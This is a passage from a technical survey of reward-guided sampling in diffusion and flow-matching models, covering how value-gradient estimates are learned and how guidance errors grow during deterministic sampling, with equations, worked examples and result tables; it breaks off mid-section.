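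For a linear reward with gradient $w$, leaving the Jacobian $D_t$ out of DPS creates an error of $(I-D_t)^\top w$. Near pure noise, $D_t$ goes to zero, so this error approaches the whole reward gradient. Leaving the Jacobian out helps only if the errors in the learned derivatives are larger than this. They apparently are in the DNA model, and Kim notes that the QGF paper also found the Jacobian harmful in offline reinforcement learning. On SD3.5, the learned derivatives were accurate enough to help, since leaving out VaLoP's pullback removed most of the gain.

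## Learning a value function whose gradient is accurate

Value networks usually learn by matching rewards, but guidance uses only the gradient of their output. Adding 5 to the output at every state leaves the guidance unchanged. Small ripples can change it far more, as in the earlier example of $0.01\sin(1000x)$, whose slope reaches 10.

### Why accurate values can have wrong slopes

A sequence of networks can converge to the right value function while the guidance never improves. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Suppose the true value function is zero between $0$ and $2\pi$, and a network has learned $\sin(nx)/n$. Its largest error is $1/n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, but its slope is $\cos(nx)$, which swings between $-1$ and $1$ for every $n$.

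A small value error does limit the slope error if the error cannot bend too sharply. On the real line, if the value error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size and its second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, the slope error is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$. For the ripple, $\varepsilon = 1/n$ and $M = n$, so this limit stays at $\sqrt2$ as $n$ grows. With $M=1$, a value error of 0.0001 allows a slope error of at most about 0.014. For a fixed $M$, making the values 100 times more accurate lowers the limit only tenfold.

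The true value function is smooth at any noisy state. Chang and colleagues prove that $h_t = e^{\lambda V_t}$ has bounded first and second derivatives even when the reward is discontinuous, because the noise smooths out the jumps. Sharp ripples in a learned value function are therefore errors, and training can try to suppress them.

### Regression on the final reward

The simplest way to learn $h_t$ is to draw a finished sample $X_1$ from the base model, add noise to get $X_t$, and train a network $h$ to predict the weight $w(X_1) = e^{\lambda r(X_1)}$ from $X_t$. The squared loss splits into two parts:

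$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X_t)-w(X_1))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(X_t)-h_t(X_t))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(w(X_1)\mid X_t)\big].$$

The second part does not depend on the network, so the loss is smallest at $h = h_t$. The guidance is then computed from $\nabla\log h$. StitchVM's training is nearly the same, with the reward in place of $w$.

Mou (2025), in *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?*, points out two weaknesses of this approach. The loss does not control the gradient, and early noisy states carry so little information about the finished sample that the training labels are very noisy. In the example with data points $-1$ and $+1$, rewards 0 and 1 and $\lambda=2$, each label is either 1 or 7.4. At $t=0.1$ the labels scatter around $h_t$ with a standard deviation of 3.2, while $h_t$ varies between noisy states by only about 0.36, so the network has to learn a trend nine times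 smaller than the scatter. Tang and Xu (2024) proposed learning the gradient with a second network, but Mou notes that this network builds on the first one and inherits its noise.

### Doob's matching

Chang and colleagues keep a single network and add a penalty on its slope. Their method, Doob's matching, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X_t)-w(X_1))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla h(X_t)\|^2\big],$$

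where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. It needs the reward of each sample but not the reward's gradient.

The penalty biases the slope towards zero, but it still helps because it shrinks sharp ripples much more than gradual trends. For data spread evenly along a line, it multiplies a wave of frequency $n$ by $1/(1+\gamma n^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a slow wave with $n=1$ keeps 99% of its height and a ripple with $n=100$ keeps 1%.

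The theory assumes that every coordinate of a finished sample lies between $-1$ and $1$, as scaled pixel values do, and that the weights satisfy $\underline{B} \le w \le \bar B$ with $\underline B > 0$. The positive lower bound excludes hard constraints, which give some samples a weight of zero. The network class must also be convex, meaning it contains every average of its members, so the theorem uses averages of networks.

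Let $s$ be the noise level after rescaling the noisy state to keep signal and noise in balance. For the straight-line mixture, $s = (1-t)/\sqrt{t^2+(1-t)^2}$, which is close to $1-t$ near the end of sampling. Chang and colleagues bound the average squared errors by

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat h - h_t\|^2 \lesssim F + \gamma^2\,\frac{d^2\bar B^2}{s^8}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat h - \nabla h_t\|^2 \lesssim \frac{F}{\gamma} + \gamma\,\frac{d^2\bar B^2}{s^8}.$$

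Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $F$ combines the errors from limited network size and limited training data. Without the penalty, the value bound is at its best but the gradient bound is infinite. The proof therefore gives no guarantee about the gradient from plain regression, although that gradient may still be accurate. A larger $\gamma$ lowers the first term of the gradient bound but increases the bias. The best compromise has $\gamma$ proportional to $\sqrt F$, and the squared gradient error then falls only as $\sqrt F$, the same square-root loss as in the inequality for functions on a line.

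With $n$ training examples and a suitable network size, the squared value error falls roughly as $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ and the squared gradient error as $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. For the guidance itself, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\log\hat h - \nabla\log h_t\|^2 \le C\,s^{-8}\,n^{-1/(d+4)}.$$

Halving this bound takes $2^{d+4}$ times as many examples, which is 64 times as many in two dimensions and 2,048 times as many for a robot action of seven numbers. For images, no possible dataset would be nearly large enough. The factor $s^{-8}$ reaches $10^8$ at a noise level of 0.1, so the guarantee holds only if the sampler stops slightly before $t=1$.

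Chang and colleagues carry the error through to the generated samples. Given a base model with small average score error, they prove

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_2^2(\text{target},\,\text{generated})\big] \le C\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The sampler needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps, the base score needs a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, and the value network needs about $\varepsilon^{-6(d+4)}$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A final correction rescales the samples and replaces any that lie too far out with zero. The result shows that the method converges to the tilted distribution, which DPS does not do in general even with unlimited computation. The result is of little use for estimating practical sample sizes, since halving $\varepsilon$ requires about a billion times as many examples even in one dimension. The main text contains no experiments.

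### The ratio of the largest to the smallest weight

All these bounds worsen as $\bar B/\underline B$ grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio is $e^\lambda$, which is about 7.4 at $\lambda=2$ and 22,000 at $\lambda=10$.

One reason is that the guidance divides by the learned function:

$$\nabla\log\hat h - \nabla\log h_t = \frac{\nabla\hat h-\nabla h_t}{\hat h} + \nabla h_t\,\frac{h_t-\hat h}{\hat h\,h_t}.$$

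Where $h_t$ is small, even a small absolute error can be a large relative error. At $\lambda=10$, an error of 1% of the largest weight is 220 times the smallest weight. The squared loss penalizes an absolute error equally whatever the size of $h_t$, so the guidance is least reliable at states that lead to low rewards, where guidance matters most.

The other reason is that the network learns on states from the base model, but guidance moves the sampler to different ones. At any noisy state, the guided sampler's density is at most $\bar B/\underline B$ times the base density. Chang and colleagues therefore multiply both the guidance error and the base-score error by this worst-case ratio when they bound the KL divergence of the generated samples.

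### Bootstrapping from later times

To avoid the very noisy labels at early times, a network can learn from its own estimates at slightly later times. This is called bootstrapping. At $t=1$ the value is the known reward, and at earlier times each round of training solves

$$\hat V_{k+1} = \arg\min_V\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat V_k(x_{t+\Delta},\,t+\Delta) - V(x_t,t)\big)^2\Big].$$

The labels are less noisy, but the errors now build up backwards in time during training. If the fit at each step can be off by 0.01, the estimate 28 steps before the end can be off by 0.28. In a deterministic sampler, the gradient error can grow faster, because each step backwards also multiplies that error by the Jacobian of the sampling step.

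The repeated fitting can diverge. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) state in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* that this can happen even with unlimited data, an exact fit in every round and a one-parameter model that can represent the true value function.

A small example shows how. Suppose a sampling path passes through an early state and a late state, and every finished sample has reward 0. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and predicts a value of $\theta$ at the early state and $2\theta$ at the late one, so $\theta=0$ is exactly right. If 90% of the training data come from the early state, each round minimises

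$$0.9\,(\theta - 2\theta_k)^2 + 0.1\,(2\theta - 0)^2,$$

and the solution is $\theta_{k+1} \approx 1.38\,\theta_k$. After ten rounds, any initial error is 26 times as large. The early state keeps copying a doubled error from the late state, and there are too few examples from the late state to correct it. With equal amounts of data from both states, $\theta_{k+1} = 0.4\,\theta_k$ and the error disappears. Regression on the final reward finds $\theta=0$ in one round whatever the proportions, because both labels are 0.

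### Using the sampler's noise to learn the slope

Mou also learns from nearby times, but in a way that provably converges and controls the slope. The method uses the equation

$$\partial_t h_t + \tilde b_t\cdot\nabla h_t + \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla^2h_t\big) = 0, \qquad h_1 = e^{\lambda r},$$

where $\tilde b_t$ is the full drift of the base SDE. In words, $h_t$ neither rises nor falls on average along the base model's trajectories. The equation for $V_t$ itself contains the square of its gradient, but taking the exponential removes that term and makes the equation linear.

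An approximate solution $\hat h$ with error $\delta = \hat h - h$ makes the left side of the equation nonzero. Mou looks for the function in a given class for which this mismatch has no component that the class could remove. The proof works because multiplying the mismatch by $\delta$ and averaging over the base trajectories gives, after integration by parts, a positive multiple of $\mathbb{E}\|\sigma_t^\top\nabla\delta\|^2$. Random noise moves the state back and forth at every step, and a steep error changes more with each movement than a flat one, so the slope error can be measured from the data.

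This leads to a bound in a norm that counts the value and its gradient together:

$$\|\delta\|_*^2 = \int_0^1\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_t^2+\|\nabla\delta_t\|^2\big]dt + \mathbb{E}[\delta_0^2]+\mathbb{E}[\delta_1^2].$$

Mou proves that $\|\hat h-h\|_*$ is at most a constant times the error of the best function in the class, plus a statistical error. For the first term to be small, the best function must also match the time derivative of $h$. The constant does not grow as the time steps become finer, so errors do not accumulate backwards over the steps, which can happen in ordinary bootstrapping. The statistical error also shrinks as the class gets closer to containing $h$, because the true $h$ satisfies the equation exactly and leaves no mismatch for noise to affect. In contrast, labels from the final reward stay noisy however good the network is.

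The algorithm solves a series of regression problems, each starting from the previous estimate. Every regression measures distance by both value and gradient, unlike in the diverging example. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until only the statistical error remains.

Mou then bounds the performance lost by using the learned guidance. Let $J$ be the expected reward minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the guided and the base trajectories. The exact guidance maximises $J$, and the learned guidance satisfies

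$$J_{\text{exact}} - J_{\text{learned}} \le C\,\|\hat h - h\|_*^{\,2/(2+\epsilon)}$$

for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, with a constant that depends on $\epsilon$. The loss is therefore almost proportional to the combined error. The bound is pessimistic for small errors, since near a maximum a small change usually costs only its square. It does however use the right measure of error. The ripple $\sin(nx)/n$ has a large combined error for every $n$, even though its value error disappears.

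The proof requires the noise to stay between two positive limits at all times, which excludes deterministic samplers. The memoryless schedule from the first section satisfies this condition only away from the endpoints, because its noise is infinite at $t=0$ and zero at $t=1$. The function class must also be convex, and Mou leaves the extension to ordinary neural networks to future work.

### Matching the gradient directly

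For deterministic samplers, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the value gradient directly in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*. Their method, VGG-Flow, uses this gradient to fine-tune the base model, but it could also guide a sampler directly. The gradient, $g_t$, is that of the value function for the same kind of control problem as in adjoint guidance flow, not that of the posterior average $V_t$. The best push is $\beta g_t$, where $\beta$ sets the strength.

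The gradient has to satisfy a consistency equation:

$$\partial_t g_t + (\nabla g_t)^\top(b_t+\beta g_t) + (\nabla b_t)^\top g_t = 0, \qquad g_1 = \nabla r.$$

Along a steered path, the first two terms together give the rate at which $g_t$ changes. The equation is therefore the continuous form of the backward recursion in adjoint guidance flow, but a network can learn it from separate points in time without going backwards through a whole path. VGG-Flow penalises the squared size of the equation's left side and uses a separate loss to penalise any mismatch between $g_t$ and $\nabla r$ at the end of the path.

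This separate loss is essential, because a network that always outputs zero satisfies the consistency equation perfectly. All the information about the reward enters at $t=1$ and has to spread backwards, so an error there affects earlier times too. Liu and colleagues multiply the end loss by 10,000 and give the network a head start:

$$g_t(x) = \eta_t\,\nabla_x r(\hat x_1) + \nu_t(x).$$

The first term is the reward gradient evaluated at the one-step prediction $\hat x_1$, without the base model's Jacobian. The factor $\eta_t = t^2$ shrinks this term at early times, when the prediction is poor. The network only has to learn the correction $\nu_t$.

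They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 for 400 updates with several methods. The table shows results for a reward that predicts aesthetic ratings. FID measures how far the images have moved from the base model's, so lower is better.

| Method | Reward | Diversity (×100) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.99 | 23.1 | 212 |
| ReFL (maximises the reward of the one-step prediction) | 10.00 | 5.6 | 1,338 |
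| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.3 | 465 |
| VGG-Flow with gradients computed along each path | 7.52 | 11.2 | 1,170 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 375 |

The last two rows are the most informative because both versions are trained toward the same optimum but estimate the gradient differently. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result of the path version partly to errors that accumulate while solving the backward equation. However, the experiment does not measure gradient accuracy, and VGG-Flow has errors too, because it approximates the derivatives in the consistency equation with finite differences and ignores second-order gradients during training, which biases the result.

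Researchers disagree on whether a network should output the value or its gradient. Liu and colleagues prefer to output the gradient because doing so has worked better in related models, but Yu and colleagues prefer the value because an unrestricted vector output may not be the gradient of any function.

### Several rewards that disagree

Yu and colleagues study guidance with several rewards at once, such as reaching a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The usual method adds up the plug-in gradients of all the rewards. For $G$ rewards, they bound the squared $W_2$ distance between the generated and the target distribution by three terms. One comes from a change in how noise and data pair up, and it is zero when the two are independent. Another is $G$ times the bound of Feng and colleagues on the plug-in error. The new term is

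$$G(G-1)\,\mu^2\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\big[1-\cos\phi_t\big]\,dt,$$

where $\mu$ is the typical length of one reward's gradient and $\cos\phi_t$ is the average cosine of the angle between two of them. It is zero when all the gradients point the same way and largest for two rewards when they point in opposite directions.

The proof of this term relies on strong assumptions. For the rewards $x$ and $-x$, which always sum to zero, the exact guidance and the sum of the two gradients are both zero, yet the new term is at its maximum. The term is zero for two identical rewards, although doubling a reward does not in general double the exact guidance. The proof also leaves out how later sampling steps can amplify an error. Disagreement between gradients is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as a measure of the error.

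The method uses it in this way. It computes a conflict score from the angles between the gradients, turns it into a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, and guides with

$$(1-\omega)\,g_{\text{plug-in}} + \omega\,\nabla V_\psi .$$

When the gradients agree, the sampler mostly follows the plug-in estimate, which takes little compute. When they conflict, it mostly follows the gradient of a learned value function $V_\psi$, which is trained only on states whose conflict score exceeds a threshold.

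Yu and colleagues train $V_\psi$ by regression on the final reward because bootstrapping can diverge. Regression suits deterministic samplers especially well because each state leads to exactly one finished sample, so the label has no noise. The network therefore learns the reward at the end of the current guided path instead of the posterior average, and its gradient is a path gradient like those in the previous section. However, the squared loss does not directly penalize errors in the slope, so $V_\psi$ could contain ripples like those of $\sin(nx)/n$.

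The correction helps most where the gradients conflict. In a two-dimensional test with two classifiers, it raised the share of samples that stayed on the correct distribution from 71.7% to 93.8% when the classifiers conflicted. When both guided samples toward the same label, the share went from 89.0% to 88.7% in one case and from 94.0% to 94.6% in the other. The next table gives success rates in percent for planning a route through a maze and for stacking cubes with a simulated robot arm. PCGrad is an older method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another.

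| Task | Summed plug-in gradients | PCGrad | Conflict-aware guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, two fixed obstacles | 16 | 27 | 79 |
| Maze, two goals | 23 | 32 | 72 |
| Maze, two moving obstacles | 42 | 46 | 61 |
| Maze, one fixed and one moving obstacle | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Cube stacking, two obstacles | 12 | 0 | 72 |
| Cube stacking, two obstacles and smooth motion | 9 | 0 | 61 |

The extra computation is modest. In the maze, training took about ten minutes, and each sample then took 168 milliseconds instead of 150. GLASS-FKS, a method that runs many samples in parallel and keeps the promising ones, reached the goal every time in the maze but took 533 milliseconds and hit more of the fixed obstacles. On cube stacking, it succeeded in only 24% to 32% of cases.

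The gains were smaller for editing photographs of faces to match two descriptions at once. A measure of whether the face still showed the same person rose from 0.543 to 0.681, while the CLIP score for matching the text hardly changed (0.290 and 0.291). Yu and colleagues report that the CLIP reward is not smooth and gives higher scores for artifacts that do not improve the image, which makes the learned correction hard to train stably.

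## How errors grow in deterministic sampling

No training method completely removes the value-gradient error $e$. The effect of each error on the sample grows if the rest of the flow drives neighbouring trajectories apart and shrinks if it pulls them together.

The exact guided velocity is $f_t = b_t + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top\nabla V_t$. The sampler instead follows $f_t+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma_t\sigma_t^\top e$ is the resulting velocity error. We assume for now that the steps are so short that the solver adds no error.

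### From one error to the finished sample

Let $x_t$ be the exact path and $y_t$ the sampler's path from the same starting noise. To compare their endpoints, imagine a path that follows the exact velocity until time $s$ and the sampler's velocity afterwards. With $s=1$ it ends at $x_1$, and with $s=0$ it ends at $y_1$. Switching earlier by a short time $ds$ shifts the state at time $s$ by $\delta_s(x_s)\,ds$. The remaining flow carries this shift to the end and multiplies it by a matrix $\Phi_s$, the derivative of the sampler's endpoint with respect to its state at time $s$. Adding up the shifts from all times gives

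$$y_1 - x_1 = \int_0^1 \Phi_s\,\delta_s(x_s)\,ds .$$

This is the Alekseev–Gröbner formula, which is exact even when the errors are large. The matrix $\Phi_s$ is the sensitivity of the remaining flow. Adjoint guidance flow uses the same kind of matrix for the base model to carry the reward's gradient back along a path.

Let $L_t$ be the Lipschitz constant of the sampler's velocity at time $t$. Two neighbouring paths can then separate at a rate of at most $L_t$ times their distance. Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the rate into a limit on the total growth:

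$$\|\Phi_s\| \le \exp\Big(\int_s^1 L_t\,dt\Big).$$

Early errors can therefore grow the most. *MintFlow* (2026), a method for making generated samples satisfy constraints, applies this reasoning to a single correction at time $s$. If $L$ is constant, the correction grows by a factor of at most $e^{L(1-s)}$ by the end of sampling. For $L=5$, this bound is 148 at $s=0$ and 1.6 at $s=0.9$.

Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2023), in *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods*, use the formula to compare whole distributions. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the squared velocity error averaged over the exact paths and over time, they prove

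$$W_2(\text{generated},\,\text{target}) \le \varepsilon\,\exp\Big(\int_0^1 L_t\,dt\Big).$$

Their theorem concerns the training error of an unguided model, but the proof works for any two sufficiently smooth velocity fields, so it also covers guidance if the target is the distribution that the exact guided flow would produce.

The bound measures the error on the exact paths and the sensitivity in the sampler's own flow. Swapping the two would require knowing the error on the sampler's own paths, and the training loss gives little information about that error. The bound also needs the limit on $L_t$, because without it a learned flow could concentrate its samples in tiny regions that the exact flow almost never visits, where large errors barely affect the average loss.

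Even the exact paths are a problem under guidance, because the models train on states of the unguided process. *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (2026) extends the theorem to errors of the base model under guidance, which adds two factors to the bound. One describes how strongly the guided velocity responds to a change in the base velocity. The other is the largest ratio between the probabilities that guided sampling and training give to the same pair of noise and data. This worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with $\lambda$, as in the bounds of Chang and colleagues.

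### Guiding through the starting noise

Wang, Barreau and colleagues (2025), in *Source-Guided Flow Matching*, leave the velocity alone and change the starting noise. Let $T$ be the map from starting noise to finished sample under the base ODE, and $\rho_0$ the density of the noise. They draw $x_0$ with probability proportional to $\rho_0(x_0)\,e^{\lambda r(T(x_0))}$ and then run the base flow as usual. With an exact base model, this produces the tilted distribution exactly. If the base velocity has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and a Lipschitz constant $L$, then

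$$W_2(\text{target},\,\text{generated}) \le e^{L}\,W_2(\text{ideal noise},\,\text{actual noise}) + \varepsilon\,e^{L}.$$

An error in the starting noise passes through the whole flow, so it can grow by the full factor $e^L$. But $L$ depends only on the base model, so it does not rise with the guidance strength. The hard part is drawing the right noise, because each evaluation of its density requires a run of the flow. In a test on handwritten digits, source guidance produced the requested digit 87.6% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a guidance formula by Feng and colleagues. However, its images were closer to the real ones, with an FID of 46.7 against 57.1.

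### Separating and approaching trajectories

The velocity fields $5x$ and $-5x$ have the same Lipschitz constant, 5, although the first drives trajectories apart and the second pulls them together. The one-sided Lipschitz constant distinguishes them. It is the smallest number $\ell_t$ for which

$$\langle x-y,\; f_t(x)-f_t(y)\rangle \le \ell_t\,\|x-y\|^2$$

at all pairs of states, which gives $5$ for the first field and $-5$ for the second. For a smooth field with Jacobian $J$, it is the largest eigenvalue of $\frac12(J+J^\top)$ at any state. As *FréchetFlow* (2026) notes, the ordinary Lipschitz constant always satisfies this inequality too, so the one-sided constant can only improve the bound.

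The distance between the exact and the actual path grows at a rate of at most $\ell_t$ times that distance, plus the size of the current error. If $\ell$ is constant and the velocity error never exceeds $\delta$, this gives

$$\|y_1-x_1\| \le \delta\,\frac{e^{\ell}-1}{\ell}.$$

Moss, Astfalck and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything*, prove a bound of this form for guided sampling with an approximate guidance gradient, with a separate term for the ODE solver's error. If $\ell$ is positive, the errors can grow exponentially. If $\ell=0$, they simply add up, and if $\ell$ is negative, their total never exceeds $\delta/|\ell|$, however long the flow runs.

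For example, take a constant velocity error of 0.01 over one unit of time:

| Rate $\ell$ | Error at the end | Bound from the ordinary Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (separating) | 0.295 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| −5 (approaching) | 0.002 | 1.48 |

The ordinary bound is five times too high when trajectories separate and about 750 times too high when they approach each other.

A better proof cannot remove the exponential growth in general. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (Kunkel, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. Two flows start from standard Gaussian noise, one with velocity $ax$ and the other with $ax+\varepsilon$. Both end in Gaussians with the same spread, but the means differ by exactly $\varepsilon(e^a-1)/a$. The 0.295 in the table is therefore the actual error for $a=5$, not just an upper limit. Kunkel points out that samplers that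 add fresh noise at each step can avoid the exponential factor if the error is measured in total variation.

### Where the base flow separates

For the straight-line mixture, Kunkel's formula for the Jacobian of the base velocity becomes

$$\nabla b_t(x) = -\frac{1}{1-t}\,I + \frac{t}{(1-t)^3}\,\mathrm{Cov}[X_1\mid X_t=x].$$

The first term pulls trajectories together, and the second pushes them apart. The second term is large where the finished sample is highly uncertain given the noisy state.

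When both the noise and the data are standard Gaussian, the two terms combine to a rate of $(2t-1)/(t^2+(1-t)^2)$. This rate rises from $-1$ at the start to $+1$ at the end, so trajectories approach each other during the first half and separate during the second. A bound based on the ordinary Lipschitz constant treats both halves as growth and gives a total factor of 2. In fact, an error made at time $s$ is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{s^2+(1-s)^2}$ by the end. This factor is largest at $s=0.5$, where it equals $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and it is 1 at $s=0$, so an error in the starting noise reaches the end at its original size.

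When the data are two equally likely points at $-1$ and $+1$, errors grow or shrink depending on where the trajectory is. At the midpoint $x=0$, the posterior variance stays at 1 until the end, and nearby trajectories separate at a rate of 2 at $t=0.5$ and 95 at $t=0.8$. Close to the path towards either point, the variance is almost zero, so nearby trajectories approach each other, at a rate of 5 at $t=0.8$.

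A small error near the midpoint can therefore change which data point the sample reaches. From $x=0.001$ at $t=0.5$, the exact flow reaches $0.18$ by $t=0.8$, where the sample is already more than 99.9% certain to end at $+1$. The path from $-0.001$ ends at $-1$. The initial gap of 0.002 grows to 2, and any smaller gap across the midpoint would also grow to 2, so no finite bound on sensitivity holds at the midpoint all the way to $t=1$.

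Few samples are close enough to the midpoint for this to happen. If we shift every state by 0.01 at $t=0.5$, about 0.5% of the samples switch to the other data point. The finished samples move by 0.0097 on average, almost the size of the original shift. The $W_2$ distance, which gives large movements more weight, is 0.14. At $t=0.8$ the same shift would switch only about one sample in 150,000, despite the higher separation rate, because almost no trajectories are left near the midpoint. For data with distinct groups, the average error can therefore be small even when a few samples change completely.

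### How large the bound is for realistic data

Benton and colleagues estimate the growth factor with a number $k\ge1$, the largest factor by which observing a noisy sample can raise the variance of the noise in it. For one common diffusion schedule, they obtain

$$W_2 \le \varepsilon\,(1/\gamma)^{k},$$

where $\gamma$ is the noise level at which sampling stops, relative to the starting noise. Distributions with a log-concave density, such as a Gaussian, have $k=1$. For a mixture of Gaussians with standard deviation $s$ and centres within a distance $R$ of the origin, $k=1+R^2/s^2$ is always enough. With $\gamma=0.01$, the factor is 100 for log-concave data. For a mixture with $R=1$ and $s=0.5$, it is $10^{10}$.

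Actual errors should usually be much smaller than the bound. They reach it only if the error points at every moment in the direction in which trajectories separate fastest, and Benton and colleagues see no reason to expect this. The bound also becomes looser towards the end of sampling, where the Lipschitz constant can grow without limit. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) criticises earlier work for simply assuming that this constant is bounded.

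Much of this growth can come from trajectories moving closer together. For data spread evenly between 0 and 1, Kunkel proves that the ordinary Lipschitz constant rises at least in proportion to $1/(1-t)$ near the end, because far from the data the posterior variance almost disappears and only the term that pulls trajectories together is left. For the same data, the formula for the Jacobian shows that the one-sided constant never exceeds 1.5. Kunkel notes that a one-sided condition would suffice for the error bound but keeps the ordinary one for consistency with earlier work. For nearly log-concave densities, *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a bound that also avoids a polynomial amplification of the learning error found in earlier analyses.

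### How guidance changes the growth rate

Guidance adds its own term to the Jacobian. If $\sigma_t$ is a number times the identity matrix, the Jacobian of the guided velocity is

$$\nabla b_t + \frac{\lambda\sigma_t^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 V_t,$$

where $\nabla^2V_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the value function. The one-sided constant of the guided flow is at most that of the base flow plus $\frac{\lambda\sigma_t^2}{2}$ times the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Raising $\lambda$ therefore does two things. It multiplies the value-gradient error, and it changes how quickly the flow amplifies that error afterwards.

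Guidance pulls trajectories together near a peak of the value function, where the curvature is negative, and drives them apart in a valley, where it is positive, towards the peaks on either side. Moss and colleagues work with Gaussian processes, which are probability models over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. They show that if $e^{\lambda r}$ is log-concave, averaging it over a Gaussian posterior keeps it log-concave, so the guidance term never drives trajectories apart. The result covers quadratic rewards with a peak and linear measurements with Gaussian noise, but not the rewards they compute with a language model, for which only the exponential bound applies.

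Errors can still grow under a well-behaved reward if the data have several groups. In the two-point example with rewards 0 and 1, the reward could be a straight line, but the expected reward at a noisy state is S-shaped and curves upward on the side of the worse point. Exact guidance moves the boundary between the two outcomes towards that side. With $\lambda=2$ and the memoryless schedule, the boundary at $t=0.5$ shifts from $0$ to about $-0.33$. The separation rate at $x=0$ falls from 2 to $-0.3$, but the rate at the new boundary is about 1.6, so sampling is still sensitive to errors there.

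With learned guidance, the curvature of the learned value function determines the sensitivity $\Phi_s$, and small ripples can make this sensitivity enormous. The value error $0.01\sin(1000x)$ from earlier has a curvature of up to 10,000. If $\lambda\sigma_t^2/2=1$ throughout, Grönwall's inequality allows errors to grow by a factor of about $e^{10{,}000}$. Yet in a flow with no other velocity, the ripple can only move a sample to its nearest peak, at most about 0.003 away. The bound is so loose because it uses the largest separation rate for the whole path, while the sample soon leaves the valley, where that rate occurs, and stops at the peak.

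### When the steps are too long

Long steps can turn an approaching flow into a separating one, as in the earlier example of an Euler step that overshot its target. To find the limit, suppose the value function has a peak at $a$ with curvature $-c$, and guidance pulls the state towards it with strength $g=\lambda\sigma_t^2/2$. An Euler step of length $\Delta$ changes the distance to the peak by

$$x_{t+\Delta}-a = (1-\Delta\,g\,c)\,(x_t-a).$$

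If $\Delta gc$ is below 1, the state approaches the peak from one side. If $\Delta gc$ is between 1 and 2, each step carries the state across the peak but still brings it closer. If $\Delta gc$ is above 2, each step moves the state further from the peak.

A small increase in guidance strength can ruin a sampler that worked well just below the limit. With 28 steps and $gc=60$, each step multiplies the distance by $1-60/28\approx-1.14$, and the whole run multiplies it by about 42. With $gc=55$, the same number of steps would shrink the distance to about a third of its initial size. With $gc=60$ and 31 steps, it would shrink to 13%. The exact flow with $gc=60$ would shrink it by a factor of $e^{60}$ in the same time.

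Sharp ripples in a learned value function also do more harm when steps are long. With ripples of $0.01\sin(1000x)$, a slope of 10 moves the state by 0.36 in a step of $1/28$, past more than 50 ripples. The state jumps to a point where the slope is almost unrelated to the previous one, instead of settling at the nearest peak.

The same instability occurs in classifier-free guidance. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) analyses DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler for diffusion models, on Gaussian data. The important directions are those where the requested class has no spread but the full dataset does. If $\nu$ is the remaining noise level and $w$ the guidance weight (the usual guidance scale minus 1), the exact guided flow shrinks the distance to the class in proportion to $\nu^{1+w}$ once the noise is low. A step from $\nu$ to $q\nu$ should therefore multiply the distance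 by $q^{1+w}$, but a DDIM step multiplies it by $1-(1+w)(1-q)$. With $w=6.5$ and $q=0.8$, the exact factor is 0.19, but the DDIM factor is $-0.5$, so the state jumps to the other side of the class.

Zhang calculates that avoiding these jumps takes about 74 steps at the common setting $w=6.5$, if the noise level falls from 80 to 0.002 by the same factor at each step. By the same formulas, about 40 steps are enough to keep the distance divided by the noise level from growing, and about 35 are enough to keep the distance itself from growing. For large $w$, all three step counts rise in proportion to $w$.

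Zhang then tested whether trained networks behave similarly, using small CIFAR-10 images and measuring how much the noise estimate that drives the sampler grew during a run. With $w=8$ and only eight steps, the estimate reached 13.3 times its initial size in the worst 5% of runs. Replacing the coefficient of the guidance term with one that is exact in the important directions reduced this to 1.65 times without extra network evaluations. The correction stabilised the sampler, but it did not improve the images on every measure. FID improved from 27.9 to 20.9, while KID, another measure of distance to real images, worsened from 0.011 to 0.018. The corrected samples were also no closer to a 512-step run with ordinary guidance.

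Taking more steps does not help if the guided flow itself moves nearby trajectories apart. This happens near the end of sampling in directions where the class has some spread but the full data distribution has none. Exact models of a class and of a dataset containing it would not have this mismatch, but two separately trained networks can. In Zhang's Gaussian model, the distance between trajectories then grows in proportion to $\nu^{-w}$ as the noise disappears, however accurate the solver is.

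### Predicting noise, velocity or the clean sample

The base network also affects the size of the error at each step. A diffusion network can predict the noise $x_0$, the velocity $x_1-x_0$ or the clean sample $x_1$. With a perfect network, all three predictions give the same posterior mean and DPS gradient. Lee and Lee (2026) study imperfect networks in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*.

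Since $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$, a sampler can recover the clean sample from any of the three outputs, but the recovery changes the size of the network's error:

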